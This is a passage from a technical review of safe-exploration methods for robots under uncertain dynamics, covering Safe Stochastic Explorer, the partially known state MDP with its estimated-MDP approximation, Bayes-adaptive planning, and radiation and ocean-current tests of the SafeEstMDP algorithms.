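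Suppose high values are dangerous and the limit is 4. A rover aims for a cell with a value of 1 and gets there 90% of the time. Otherwise it skids into a neighbouring cell with a value of 8. To keep the example simple, the rover knows both values exactly.

| What the rover checks | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The cell it aims for | 1 | passes |
| The average over both cells | 1.7 | passes |
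| The worse of the two cells | 8 | fails |

Checking only the target cell ignores the possible skid, and averaging over both cells lets the good one make up for the bad one. Either way, the rover accepts a 10% chance of an accident each time it makes the move. Better readings would not reduce this risk, since the rover already knows everything about both cells.

### Certifying every possible landing

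Shinde and colleagues build their algorithm, Safe Stochastic Explorer, on GoOSE. The agent knows p(x′ | x, a), the probability that action a in state x leads to x′. It doesn't know the safety feature q, which must stay at or below a limit q_T at every step. As in GoOSE, another program supplies the target. The seed must be a set in which the agent always has an action that is certain to keep it safe.

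With a finite set of states, the agent enlarges its safe set in three steps. It first uses the GP and a Lipschitz constant to find the states whose values are within the limit. Next it removes those without a reliable way back. A state stays in the set only if it has an action that might bring the agent closer to the old safe set and cannot take it outside the remaining states. Removing one state can therefore disqualify another. For example, if the only way back from a state involves a possible skid into a dead end, that state must be removed once the dead end is. The agent repeats the check until nothing changes. Finally, it keeps only the states it can reach by actions whose possible outcomes are all in the remaining set.

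A rover may need several attempts to get back. If each attempt at a climb is known to have an independent 30% chance of success, and a failed attempt leaves the rover where it was, the rover will eventually get up, taking 3.3 attempts on average. The same reasoning was a mistake for Moldovan and Abbeel's crater rover, because its climb worked either always or never.

The agent checks only whether an outcome is possible, so its probability hardly matters. A one-in-a-million skid into an uncertified cell rules out a move just as a 50% skid would, and the rover in the two-outcome example has to find another route. Because the rule is this strict, randomness in the moves adds no risk. The only remaining danger is a wrong estimate of the feature, as in SafeMDP.

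Shinde and colleagues tested this on eight maps with hazards such as craters and quicksand, where each move went as intended only 35% of the time. The GoOSE version failed in 65% of its runs. Safe Stochastic Explorer reached the goal in all 80 of its runs without entering unsafe ground, though 80 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. It visited an average of 1,747 states per run, compared with 564 for the GoOSE version, partly because so many of the GoOSE runs ended early in an accident.

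### When a move could end anywhere

The strict rule breaks down if errors follow a bell curve, because then every place is a possible landing, however unlikely, and the agent could never move. For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues therefore combine two uncertainties in one prediction, the GP's uncertainty about the feature and the uncertainty about where the robot will land. They approximate the result by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and accept a move if

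μ + β · σ ≤ q_T

The multiplier β sets the level of caution. Unlike the average in the two-outcome table, this test accounts for the spread of outcomes, but it can still miss a rare, serious one. If the skid in the example had a probability of 2% instead of 10%, μ would be 1.14 and σ would be 0.98. With β = 2, the total would be 3.1, so the rover would make the move, although one attempt in fifty would end at 8.

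The continuous version also does not guarantee a way back, so the robot can get stuck. When the robot finds nothing left to explore, an optional rule lowers β by 1% at a time, down to 1.45, which trades some safety for progress.

Shinde and colleagues ran each method 425 times on the same eight maps. The robot moved in steps of 0.5, with random errors that had a standard deviation of about 0.32 in each direction.

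| Method | Reached the goal safely | Entered unsafe ground | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE version | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| GoOSE version, β lowered when stuck | 48% | 51% | under 1% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, β lowered when stuck | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Shinde and colleagues attribute most of their method's failures to poorly chosen GP settings. Lowering β fixed most of the stalled runs but caused three more accidents per hundred runs. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a warehouse robot, but a failure rate of 7% would already be too high for a planetary rover.

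### Pushing past unknown objects

The same method can treat contact with an unfamiliar object as a random move. Shinde and colleagues consider a robot arm that has to cross a table crowded with containers that look identical but differ in weight and balance. The arm cannot avoid touching the containers but must not tip any of them by more than 18 degrees.

When a container moves, the hazard moves with it, so readings tied to a point on the table soon become useless. The robot therefore uses a separate GP for each container to learn how it responds to the arm's position relative to it. A position is safe only if it is safe for every container. Tipping begins abruptly on contact, and GPs model abrupt changes poorly, so Shinde and colleagues add a cost that rises gradually as the arm gets closer. The safe area on the table can shrink as the containers move, much as it does when certificates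 expire in ST-SafeMDP. The method does not account for one container knocking over another.

In 55 simulated runs over 11 layouts, a version that ignored randomness crossed safely in 36% and tipped a container too far in 51%. Safe Stochastic Explorer succeeded in 82% and failed in 4%. When it assumed slightly more random movement, it had no accidents but succeeded in only 76%. A real arm with a spatula also crossed two arrangements of Pringles cans, weighted with rocks and packing foam, without tipping any too far. That test used a very weak baseline, an arm that drove straight for the goal.

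### Known odds, whatever the ground is like

GP-based methods for safe exploration assumed deterministic transitions when Roderick and colleagues described them in 2020, but Safe Stochastic Explorer, by Shinde and colleagues, now allows random ones. Roderick and colleagues' own algorithm already handled random transitions with unknown probabilities, but it had to know in advance which actions were immediately dangerous. Brogat-Motte and colleagues likewise learn random dynamics within safe regions specified beforehand. Safe Stochastic Explorer instead assumes that the transition probabilities are known but the hazards are not.

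Those odds still cannot depend on the feature the agent is learning about, even though one of Shinde and colleagues' motivating examples is a rover skidding over a surface it has never seen.

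## Making the unknown feature part of the state

Budd considers an underwater vehicle that has to map the currents in a stretch of open sea. On each dive, the vehicle picks one of six directions, travels at 1.8 metres per second relative to the water, and surfaces after a fixed time. The map consists of hexagonal cells with sides of 1.2 kilometres, and each dive aims for a cell about 4.2 kilometres away, which takes about 38 minutes to reach. In that time, a steady sideways current of 0.5 metres per second carries the vehicle 1,155 metres off course, so it can surface in the wrong cell.

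The current also affects whether the vehicle is safe when it surfaces. A cell with no more than 10 metres of water is always unsafe because the vehicle could hit the seabed, but the vehicle has depth charts that show where these cells are. A deeper cell is unsafe if the current runs at more than about 0.25 metres per second towards a shallow neighbour, because the current could push the vehicle into the shallows before the next dive.

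A separate safety function can describe only part of this. An engineer could define a cell's safety feature as the speed of the current towards its shallow neighbours, and SafeMDP could learn which cells are below the limit. But SafeMDP also needs a fixed graph of moves, which depends on the unknown currents. Safe Stochastic Explorer allows for drift, but not for drift probabilities that depend on the current. Budd's vehicle may surface in its target cell or in any of the six cells around it, so Safe Stochastic Explorer would have to certify all seven as safe before every dive. The vehicle could not rule out the cells on the shallow side even if it had measured a current running away from the shallows.

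### What changes when the current joins the state

Budd's solution is to make the current part of the state. A state is then a pair, such as a particular cell together with an eastward current of 0.3 metres per second. Everything in an MDP that depends on the state can now depend on the current too:

- **Movement.** The current changes the odds of surfacing in each cell. If it is faster than the vehicle, a move against it becomes impossible. Steep ground can similarly make a wheeled robot more likely to slip.
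- **Cost.** A trip against the current can take longer.
- **Several dimensions.** A current has an eastward and a northward component. A GP with two outputs can use readings of one component to improve its predictions of the other, or an engineer can use a separate GP for each.
- **Mixed safety rules.** The rule for the underwater vehicle combines the depth, which the vehicle knows, with the current, which it has to discover.

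### A known vehicle in unknown water

Stephens et al. (2024) call this model a partially known state MDP (PKSMDP) in *Planning under uncertainty for safe robot exploration using Gaussian process prediction*, the article that Budd's thesis reprints. It has a finite set V of waypoints and an unknown function f that gives the feature value at each one. The other parts are:

- a state (v, o), where v is the robot's waypoint and o = f(v) is the feature value there
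- a set of actions, each an attempt to move to a neighbouring waypoint
- a transition function T((v, o), a, v′), the probability that action a leads from v to v′ when the feature at v is o
- a cost function C((v, o), a)
- a safety function φ(v, o), which is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not.

The transition function gives the probability of each next waypoint v′ but not of the feature value there, because that value is already fixed at f(v′), even though the robot does not know it yet.

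The robot knows every part of the model except f, which it can measure, with some noise, at its own location. If it knew the current, it could predict how it would drift and decide whether it was in danger. The PKSMDP therefore treats the robot as known and the water as unknown, whereas Turchetta and colleagues treat movement as known and safety as unknown. In a PKSMDP, both movement and safety are uncertain because the current is, and the robot learns about both from a single measurement of the current. SafeMDP's problem is the special case in which the feature has no effect on movement, every move has one certain outcome, and φ compares a single number with a threshold.

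The PKSMDP also lets the robot learn about movement faster. When transitions are unknown, an agent usually has to learn their probabilities by trying actions, although Roderick and colleagues' agent can transfer what it learns between analogous actions. A robot in a PKSMDP can measure the current and look up the probabilities.

However, this approach requires an accurate model of how the vehicle responds to every possible current, and current readings cannot correct errors in that model. The transition function also uses only the current at the start of a move, but the vehicle may meet quite different currents during a four-kilometre trip.

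Budd and others first published the model in 2020 under the name U-MDP, for MDP with unknown feature values. The RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for nuclear sites, reported a test of it on gamma radiation readings that a wheeled robot had collected in a neutron laboratory. That version's replanning method worked only if the feature did not affect movement, a condition that radiation met. A later form of the U-MDP does not require a map of waypoints, which makes the PKSMDP a special case of it.

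### Turning the model into an ordinary MDP

Standard MDP algorithms cannot solve a PKSMDP, because f is unknown and its values are continuous. They can solve an approximation of it, the estimated MDP (EstMDP).

To build the EstMDP, the robot first divides the range of feature values into intervals. Each EstMDP state is a waypoint together with an interval for each component of the feature. Budd divides each of the current's two components into three intervals, from −0.65 to −0.25, from −0.25 to 0.25, and from 0.25 to 0.65 metres per second. This gives nine combinations, so the vehicle's map of 432 cells produces 3,888 states. Radiation needs only two intervals, one below the limit and one above, because it does not affect how the robot moves.

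Next, the robot averages the transition probabilities over each interval. For a single feature and an interval I from l to u, the average is

T̄((v, I), a, v′) = 1/(u − l) · ∫ T((v, o), a, v′) do

where the integral runs from l to u. Budd had no formula for the underwater vehicle's drift, only a simulator. The thesis therefore takes 100 evenly spaced currents from each of the nine combinations, runs the simulator 20 times with each current, and counts how often the vehicle surfaces in each cell.

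The GP then supplies the probability of each interval at the next waypoint, given the set D of all readings so far. Multiplying the two gives the EstMDP's transition function:

T_D((v, I), a, (v′, I′)) = T̄((v, I), a, v′) · P(f(v′) ∈ I′ | D)

Finally, the robot marks a state (v, I) as unsafe if any value in I would be unsafe at v. This is cautious but can rule out states that are probably safe. If the limit were 0.4 metres per second, the interval from 0.25 to 0.65 would count as unsafe even where the current was probably 0.3. Budd avoids this by placing an interval boundary at the limit.

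The result is an ordinary MDP with a forbidden set, so the robot can solve reach-avoid problems in it with standard methods. Each new reading changes the GP's predictions, and the robot rebuilds the EstMDP to match.

Narrower intervals describe the feature better but add states, especially when the feature has several dimensions. With ten intervals per component instead of three, the vehicle's map would have 43,200 states.

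### One dive with two intervals

In a made-up example, a vehicle in cell A aims for cell B. The current always runs east, at up to 0.6 metres per second. It sweeps the vehicle past B into cell C with a probability numerically equal to its speed in metres per second, so a current of 0.2 metres per second carries the vehicle into C 20% of the time. B lies in deep water and is safe in any current. C has shallow water to the east, so it is safe only if the current there is below 0.3 metres per second.

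The EstMDP has two intervals, weak (0 to 0.3) and strong (0.3 to 0.6). The average chance of overshooting is 0.15 in a weak current and 0.45 in a strong one. Suppose the GP gives a 70% chance of a strong current at B and a 40% chance at C.

| Where the vehicle surfaces | Weak current at A | Strong current at A |
|---|---|---|
| B, weak current | 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255 | 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 |
| B, strong current | 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595 | 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385 |
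| C, weak current | 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.090 | 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.270 |
| C, strong current (unsafe) | 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.060 | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.180 |

A strong current at A raises the risk of the dive from 6% to 18%. In practice the difference would be larger, because a strong reading at A would also raise the GP's estimate for C. A separate safety function could represent the 40% chance that C is dangerous, but it could not use the reading at A to predict how likely the vehicle is to end up at C.

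Averaging also causes an error in this example. If the current at A is 0.31, the true risk is 0.31 × 0.4, or about 12%, and the EstMDP overestimates it. If the current is 0.59, the true risk is about 24%, and the EstMDP underestimates it. Averaging the transitions can therefore make a plan look safer than it is, which the rule for marking unsafe intervals cannot do.

The EstMDP starts from whichever interval contains the sensor reading, so noise can put it in the wrong interval when the true value is near a boundary. The noise in Budd's simulations has a standard deviation of 0.03 metres per second, so a true current of 0.29 metres per second would read as strong about 37% of the time.

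### Treating each place separately

The EstMDP is easy to solve partly because it treats the feature values at different waypoints as independent, an assumption known as rectangularity. The GP does use correlations between waypoints when it learns from real readings, so a strong current measured at A raises its estimates for B and C. But when the robot plans several moves ahead, an imagined strong current at B doesn't change the odds at C.

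Depending on the plan, this can make the robot too cautious or too confident. Suppose two neighbouring cells each have a 90% chance of being safe and are so close together that either both are safe or neither is. A robot that has to cross both has a 90% chance of crossing safely, but the EstMDP predicts 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Now suppose the robot has two ways home, each with a 90% chance of being open, and the same current would block both. The chance that at least one is open is 90%, but the EstMDP predicts 99%.

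Independence also removes any reason to take a measurement as part of a plan. It would often make sense for the vehicle to check the current at B and avoid C if the reading is high. But in the EstMDP, a reading at B carries no information about C, so a detour to take one appears to waste time. Budd's exploration algorithm therefore has to reward informative destinations separately.

Some methods plan for the worst environment considered possible instead of relying on such probabilities. But these robust methods usually assume independence too. Budd points out that the worst case at sea would then be a current that runs straight against the vehicle whichever way it turns. No real current behaves like that, so a plan made for it would be far too cautious.

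### A blocked passage that keeps reopening

The EstMDP also treats an unknown feature value as random. The model draws a new value each time a plan enters a waypoint, even on repeat visits, whereas the value in the real environment stays the same.

Suppose strong currents may block a narrow passage, and the GP gives a 10% chance that it is open. The robot can approach the passage, find out whether it is open, and back away safely if it is not. In the EstMDP, each approach has a fresh 10% chance of finding the passage open.

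| Number of tries | Chance of getting through, according to the EstMDP | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

If the number of tries is unlimited, the EstMDP's probability of success approaches 100%. Because Budd's reach-avoid rule prioritizes success over cost, the robot tries the passage repeatedly instead of taking a much quicker route that is 99% safe.

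Once the robot has visited the passage and found it blocked, the GP is almost certain of the value there, so the rebuilt EstMDP no longer includes a new chance of finding it open. Budd's exploration algorithm also checks after each new reading whether the current plan is still good enough. If the robot can turn around, the mistake wastes one trip.

However, the robot doesn't have that reading yet when it decides whether to set out. Suppose it can drop into a basin whose only exit is this passage. In the EstMDP, the robot has a nearly 100% chance of getting out, but the true chance is 10%. If the passage is blocked, the robot finds out only after it is trapped. The penalty that Moldovan and Abbeel add to their average model would keep the robot out of the basin.

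This error arises when a feature blocks movement without doing harm. If entering the passage in a strong current wrecked the robot, there would be no second try, and the EstMDP would correctly predict a 10% chance of success. For a hazard like radiation, drawing new values can make the robot too cautious. If a plan crosses the same unmeasured cell on the way out and on the way back, the EstMDP counts the risk twice, although a cell that was safe the first time will still be safe the second time. The problem is therefore most serious for hazards that affect where the robot can go, which are the ones the PKSMDP was designed to include.

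### Planning with changing beliefs

To avoid both approximations, a planner has to consider whole environments, in which nearby values are consistent with each other and a blocked passage stays blocked. It also has to consider how its beliefs will change as it acts.

The general model for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the state and keeps a belief about what it might be. In the underwater problem, the vehicle knows where it is but cannot see the map of currents. If the environment does not change during the mission, the problem can also be written as a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its state is the full history of actions and observations, which determines what the agent should believe.

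Course slides from PRISM, a project that develops software for checking probabilistic models, give a small example. A vehicle tries to move one cell north in an unknown current. Five possibilities start out equally likely: no current, or one running north, south, east or west. The move always succeeds under two of them and succeeds 80% of the time under the other three, or 88% overall. If the vehicle stays where it was, the current must run south, because none of the others could have held it back. The next attempt therefore has an 80% chance of success, whereas a model that kept averaging over all five possibilities would still give 88%.

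In the passage example, the planner would account for the fact that one failed try rules out success on all later ones, so it would predict a 10% chance of success and search for another route. It could also estimate the value of a measurement by comparing what it would do after a high reading with what it would do after a low one.

The drawback is computation time. The time needed to solve an EstMDP grows polynomially with the number of waypoints, whereas planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Stephens et al. give this as their reason for using the EstMDP, and add that planning far ahead is less useful when the model of the environment is inaccurate. This argument is fair early in a mission, when most predictions far from the robot are little more than guesses, but it is weaker for a decision like entering the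 basin, where looking just a few steps ahead would have shown the danger.

### Drawing a whole environment for each trial

Budd, Duckworth and colleagues, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Single-Episode Missions in Partially Unknown Environments* (2022), present a planner that approximates the Bayes-adaptive solution with a manageable amount of computation. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate many possible futures from the robot's current position and stores the results in a tree of actions and observations. It runs more simulations along the branches with the lowest estimated cost.

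Earlier planners of this kind updated the GP after every imagined reading, so that later predictions in the same trial would reflect it. Each update is slow, and planning requires a great many. Budd and colleagues instead draw a complete map of the feature from the GP at the start of each trial, and the planner uses that map throughout. Each map agrees with all the real readings so far. In the passage example, about 10% of the maps show the passage open and the rest show it blocked. If it is blocked, it stays blocked for the whole trial, however often the simulated robot returns.

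The simulated robot discovers each value on the map only when it reaches that location, and the tree groups the trials by the values the robot has found. The branch that follows a high reading at B contains only trials whose maps have a high value at B, and most of those maps also have high values nearby. The planner therefore accounts for what a high reading at B implies for C without updating the GP.

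Budd and colleagues prove that every possible history has the same probability under this method as under the slower one. The proof relies on the chain rule of probability. For example, drawing the values in three cells at once gives the same distribution as drawing the first, updating the GP, drawing the second, updating again and drawing the third.

Two maps almost never contain exactly the same continuous reading, so each trial would start its own branch. To prevent this, the planner groups similar readings. In the radiation test, a reading joins an existing branch if it is within a factor of about 2.7 of the branch's central value. Costs still use the exact values, but such broad groups make the simulated robot's knowledge less precise than a real robot's would be.

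### Results and computing cost

Budd and colleagues tested their planner on two simulated problems in which a robot had to reach either a single goal or any one of several. In the reactor room, the aim was to minimise the robot's total exposure to radiation. In a ten-kilometre square of sea with currents from real ocean data, the aim was to minimise travel time. They compared their planner with two others that update the GP during the search, and ran each one 25 times per problem at several time limits.

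The planner completed about 40 times as many trials per second as one comparison method and about 100 times as many as the other, and it reached the goal at a significantly lower cost in both settings. At sea, with one second of planning per move, its cost was close to the lowest expected cost possible with full knowledge of the currents.

In the reactor room, the robot keeps absorbing radiation while it plans, so longer planning produced better routes but sometimes raised total exposure. With three seconds of planning per move, the robot spent about half its time standing still.

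These results are good evidence that drawing whole maps saves time, but they do not test the main advantage of putting the feature in the state. Every move in both settings reached its intended destination, and the feature changed only the cost. The model allows a current to carry the vehicle into a different cell, but the experiments did not include this. The planner also assumes that readings have negligible noise.

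The size of the map is another limit. With n readings and m places on the map, the computation for drawing maps grows with (n + m)³. Budd puts the practical limit at a few thousand places. The sea in the experiment had 360 cells. A map with 5,000 cells, like Moldovan and Abbeel's map of Mars, would take roughly 2,700 times as much computation. The robot has to repeat the most computationally intensive part only after a real reading, and it can then draw any number of maps with little extra computation. Faster approximate methods for GPs exist, but Budd and colleagues left them to future work.

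QMDP and Thompson sampling are simpler planners that also work with whole environments. QMDP solves the problem separately for each possible environment and averages the results. This assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so the agent never acts just to gain information. Thompson sampling draws a single environment and acts as if it were the true one. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Bayrooti, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that with GP-type models the method's average shortfall in reward shrinks towards zero over repeated episodes. However, a robot on a single mission has no later episodes in which to make up for a bad draw. Thompson sampling would also be dangerous around hazards. If a cell has a 10% chance of being above the radiation limit, the robot would treat it as safe in 90% of draws.

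### Why a cheap route may not be a safe one

The planner of Budd and colleagues minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal. It is not a safe-exploration method, because it has no forbidden states and no limit on the probability of an accident. In the reactor room, it would send the robot through a cell far above the safety limit if the shortcut lowered the total exposure.

An engineer could add a large penalty for entering an unsafe cell, but the vehicle would then trade the risk of an accident against travel time. If the penalty were equal to 10,000 seconds of travel, the vehicle would accept a 1% risk of being wrecked to save two minutes. A larger penalty would make it more careful but would not guarantee any particular level of safety.

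Budd suggests that replacing the EstMDP with a more accurate model could make exploration safer or faster, but considers it challenging to keep the computation fast enough. The exploration algorithm in the thesis therefore plans with the EstMDP and relies on frequent checks against new readings to catch its mistakes.

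## Exploring with the estimated model: the algorithm and its tests

Stephens et al. use the EstMDP in two exploration algorithms. SafeEstMDP-Process is for a robot that has a map of its surroundings and must learn where the hazard is. SafeEstMDP-Map is for a robot that must also build the map. In both, the robot picks a waypoint worth visiting and sets off towards it. It takes a reading at each new waypoint on the way, then checks whether to continue.

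### Choosing where to measure next

SafeEstMDP-Process first lists the waypoints that the robot has not visited, that the GP predicts are safe with probability above a chosen level p_min, and where the variance of the GP's prediction is at least a cutoff η. In the radiation tests, p_min is 0.99 and η is 0.01, compared with a variance of 1 before any readings. With the settings of those tests, readings in all eight cells around a cell are enough to bring its variance below η, so the robot does not have to enter every cell.

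A cell that is probably safe may still be dangerous to get to, or to leave. The robot therefore uses the EstMDP to calculate two probabilities for each candidate v:

- p_reach is the highest probability with which any policy gets the robot from its current state to v without entering an unsafe state, v included.
- p_return is the highest probability with which any policy gets the robot safely from v to a waypoint it has already visited, assuming that v is safe.

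The feature value at v is still unknown, so p_return is an average over the safe intervals there, weighted by each interval's probability under the GP. The underwater vehicle needs this average because its chance of getting back depends on the current it finds when it surfaces. If either probability is below p_min, the robot drops the candidate.

SafeMDP has the same two requirements, but it treats each as either met or not met and expands the admitted set one move at a time. SafeEstMDP-Process can accept a goal several moves beyond the visited cells, as long as the risk along the whole path is small enough. Suppose every unvisited cell on a route has a 99.7% chance of being safe. Because the EstMDP treats the cells as independent, a route through three of them has a 99.1% chance of being safe and is accepted, while a route through four has a 98.8% chance and is rejected.

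The algorithm requires only that the robot can get back to some visited waypoint with probability at least p_min. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Exploring hazardous environments with mobile robots* describes a stronger guarantee, that the robot "can always safely return to its starting location". The difference hardly matters in the reactor room, because every move works in both directions and the robot can retrace its steps from any visited cell. At sea, a vehicle that gets back to a visited cell could still drift off its old route on the way home.

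The robot then scores the remaining candidates:

score = variance × (expected cost)^(−γ₁) × (p_reach · p_return − p_min²)^γ₂

The variance measures how much the robot would learn at the waypoint, and the cost term is the expected cost of getting there. The product p_reach · p_return is the probability of a safe round trip. Because both factors are at least p_min, the bracket is never negative, and a waypoint that only just passes both tests scores close to zero. The weights on cost and risk, γ₁ and γ₂, are 1 and 0.8 in both the radiation and ocean tests.

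To save time, the robot sorts the candidates by variance and evaluates them in batches, eight at a time in the radiation tests. It moves on to the next batch only if nothing in the current one passes, so it can overlook a nearby waypoint that is ninth on the list. If no candidate passes, exploration ends and the robot stops where it is.

### One choice between two waypoints

Suppose a robot in the reactor room has two candidates left in its batch. The nearer one is beside an area where radiation is rising, and the farther one is in a safer part of the room. The numbers in this example are invented, except for p_min and the weights, which come from the radiation tests.

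| | Near waypoint | Far waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected cost | 3 m | 5 m |
| p_reach | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| p_return | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Probability of a safe round trip | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Score | 0.0038 | 0.0048 |

The near waypoint offers two-thirds more information per metre of travel, but the robot chooses the far one because the round trip has a 0.2% risk of an accident instead of 1.3%. It would make the same choice even if the far waypoint were 6.4 metres away.

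A difference of about one percentage point has this much effect because the formula subtracts p_min² first. With p_min at 0.99, the bracketed term cannot exceed 0.0199. It is 0.0069 for the near waypoint and 0.0179 for the far one, so the far waypoint's remaining margin of safety is more than twice as large. A third waypoint with a p_reach of 0.985 would not get a score, however close or informative it was.

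The table gives the cost of the safest route to each waypoint, because the reach-avoid rule puts safety before cost. A nearby waypoint therefore scores poorly if the safest route to it is a long detour. Budd suggests that the robot could make better choices if it compared several routes to each goal, each with a different combination of cost and risk.

### Checking the plan after every reading

After taking a reading at a new waypoint, the robot rebuilds the EstMDP. Before its next move, it recalculates the probability that its current policy will reach the goal safely from there. If the probability has fallen below p_min, the robot gives up the goal and chooses another.

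The robot could instead compute a new best policy after every move, but this would take far longer. To check an existing policy, the robot only has to calculate its chance of success, because the policy fixes one action for each state. To find a new policy, it has to compare all the moves available in each state, up to eight per cell on the radiation grids, separately for every candidate goal. In timing tests in Budd's thesis, solving the EstMDP took much longer than building it, even though building it includes all the GP's predictions. On maps of this size, a faster estimator like the one in CoLSAFE-MDP would therefore save little time, and solving the EstMDP less often would save more.

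A new reading can show that a route is more dangerous than the robot expected, but if the hazard does not affect movement, the robot's moves still lead where it planned. A current does affect movement, so a reading can also show that the plan will never work. Budd gives an example much like the blocked passage, in which a robot that followed its policy without checking it would go back and forth forever. A robot that checks its policy finds from its first reading at the obstacle that the policy cannot succeed.

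The check also helps when the model was right but the robot was unlucky. For example, a vehicle may surface in a cell it had only a small chance of reaching, from which the old policy is no longer safe enough. In the ocean tests, the vehicle also abandons a goal if the expected cost from its current position is more than twice what it calculated for that position when it chose the goal.

The check covers only the route to the goal, so if a reading makes the route back look dangerous, the robot does not respond until it next chooses a goal. No check can reverse a move that has already trapped the robot, so the robot has to catch some of the EstMDP's mistakes when it chooses its goal.

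The score catches some of them. If a goal lies beyond a passage with a 10% chance of being open, the expected number of attempts in the EstMDP is ten. With γ₁ at 1, this cuts the score to roughly a tenth of its value for a passage that is certainly open. But the score includes only the cost of reaching the goal. For the basin whose single exit may be blocked, that cost is low, and the repeated attempts come on the way out. The return test uses only the probability of getting out, which is nearly 100% in the EstMDP, so the robot could still choose a goal inside the basin.

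### Four hundred runs in simulated radiation

Stephens et al. compared SafeEstMDP-Process with SafeMDP, the algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, in simulations of the reactor room and of a 35-by-28-metre section of an underground mine at Corsham in England, which the researchers had scanned to make a map. They divided both into one-metre cells and let the robot move to any of the eight neighbouring cells.

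For each place, the researchers generated 20 radiation layouts and ran each algorithm ten times on every layout, for a total of 400 runs per algorithm. Half the layouts had 5 to 30 separate sources, and the other half had a continuous field of varying strength. The researchers discarded any layout where the robot could safely reach less than 40% or more than 90% of the map. The sensor had an error of about 3%.

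The two algorithms identified similar shares of the safely reachable area, and their final GPs were about equally accurate. Neither algorithm entered an unsafe cell in any run, but in a separate test with the same lengthscale, a few runs of SafeEstMDP-Process did. SafeEstMDP-Process had a clearly lower total travel cost, especially where much of the map was safe. In the most open layout, both algorithms explored nearly everything, but SafeEstMDP-Process did so at about one fifth of the cost.

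Some layouts were difficult for both. In one, the robot started right next to an unsafe area and found no move that was safe enough, so it explored almost nothing. In another, it started in a corridor and had to move towards higher radiation before it could turn a corner into the rest of the map. Most runs there covered close to 80% of the safe area, but some covered less than 10% because a few readings had come out too high by chance, and no way round the corner passed the safety tests. An algorithm that stops when nothing passes its tests cannot recover from such readings, though one more measurement in the same place might have been enough.

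Making the feature part of the state contributed nothing to the saving in travel. Radiation does not affect how the robot moves, and every move in these tests reached its intended cell, so a separate safety function would describe the problem equally well. The tests could include SafeMDP for the same reason.

Stephens et al. attribute the saving to the robot's choice of goals, which can be several moves away and which it scores partly by the cost of the trip. No test removed the multi-step goals alone, so it is unclear how much each of these two differences from SafeMDP contributes. The cost term does matter, because the total cost fell when the researchers increased γ₁. The robot then preferred closer goals and had to choose new ones more often, which took more computing. Changing γ₂ had little effect on the total cost, and too few runs ended in accidents to show how it affected safety.

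SafeMDP is also a weak baseline on this measure. GoOSE, which keeps the separate safety function, needed only 13% of SafeMDP's travel to find a safe path to a known goal. The task was different, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of SafeMDP's travel is easy to avoid. Comparing SafeEstMDP-Process with GoOSE, with a suitable way of giving GoOSE its targets, would have been more informative.

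### Thirty dive missions in ocean currents

The underwater tests do use the richer model, because the current affects where the vehicle surfaces. Stephens et al. used real depth and current data from three areas of sea, near the Faroe Islands, Guernsey and Norway, each about 43 by 37 kilometres. They ran SafeEstMDP-Process ten times in each area, with p_min lowered to 0.95.

The vehicle did not surface in an unsafe cell in any of the 30 runs, but so few runs cannot rule out a true failure rate of up to about 10% per mission. The vehicle also learned the currents accurately and identified most of the safe cells in all three areas.

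Much of that coverage required no exploration. About 90% of the cells near the Faroe Islands and Guernsey, and 83% of those near Norway, are safe regardless of the current, and the vehicle's charts show this before the first dive. In the best runs near Norway, the vehicle identified about 93% of the safe cells. It never reached the north-eastern corner of the map, which lies beyond a narrow channel with possibly dangerous cells on both sides.

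The tests had no baseline because, as Stephens et al. explain, existing algorithms such as SafeMDP cannot handle moves whose outcomes are random and depend on an unknown feature. But they could have compared their algorithm with a version that ignored the current in its transition probabilities. Without that comparison, the tests show that the richer model is practical on a map of 432 cells, but not how many accidents it prevents or how much travel it saves.

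The algorithm also had an unusually good model of the vehicle, because the same simulator supplied the EstMDP's transition probabilities and determined where the vehicle surfaced. The model could still be wrong, because the real current data varied along each dive while the EstMDP used only the current at the start. But a real vehicle would also respond to currents somewhat differently from its simulator, and we cannot tell from these runs how much of this error the algorithm can tolerate.

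### Exploring without a map

SafeEstMDP-Map is for unmapped places. The robot measures the distance to surrounding surfaces with a lidar (a laser scanner) and uses the measurements to build an occupancy map, which marks each small piece of space as free, occupied or unknown.

The algorithm also needs a network of waypoints, which the robot extends as it goes. From its current position, the robot traces imaginary rays outwards in all horizontal directions. It places waypoints at regular intervals along each ray until the ray meets an obstacle on the occupancy map or reaches its maximum length. If a new waypoint would be very close to an existing one, the robot uses the existing one instead. It connects neighbouring waypoints in both directions and weights each connection by the distance between them.

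This version assumes that every move succeeds. Stephens et al. made that assumption because using lidar data to estimate how likely a move is to fail is a separate problem. The exploration algorithm could use such estimates if another program supplied them. SafeEstMDP-Map also does not currently use the feature's effect on movement.

The aim is now to map as much space as possible, and the hazard matters only because the robot has to avoid it. The score therefore uses the volumetric gain instead of the GP's variance. This gain estimates how much unmapped space the robot would see from a waypoint. It is 1 if the robot would see only unmapped space and 0 if walls enclosed the robot completely. In the tests, a waypoint needs a gain of at least 0.1 to count as informative.

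With the changed aim in SafeEstMDP-Map, the robot could get stuck if it visited only waypoints with new views, because a waypoint can help it judge safety without offering a new view. This problem does not arise in SafeEstMDP-Process, where uncertainty about the hazard is a reason to visit a waypoint, and the reading the robot takes there also helps it judge the waypoints beyond.

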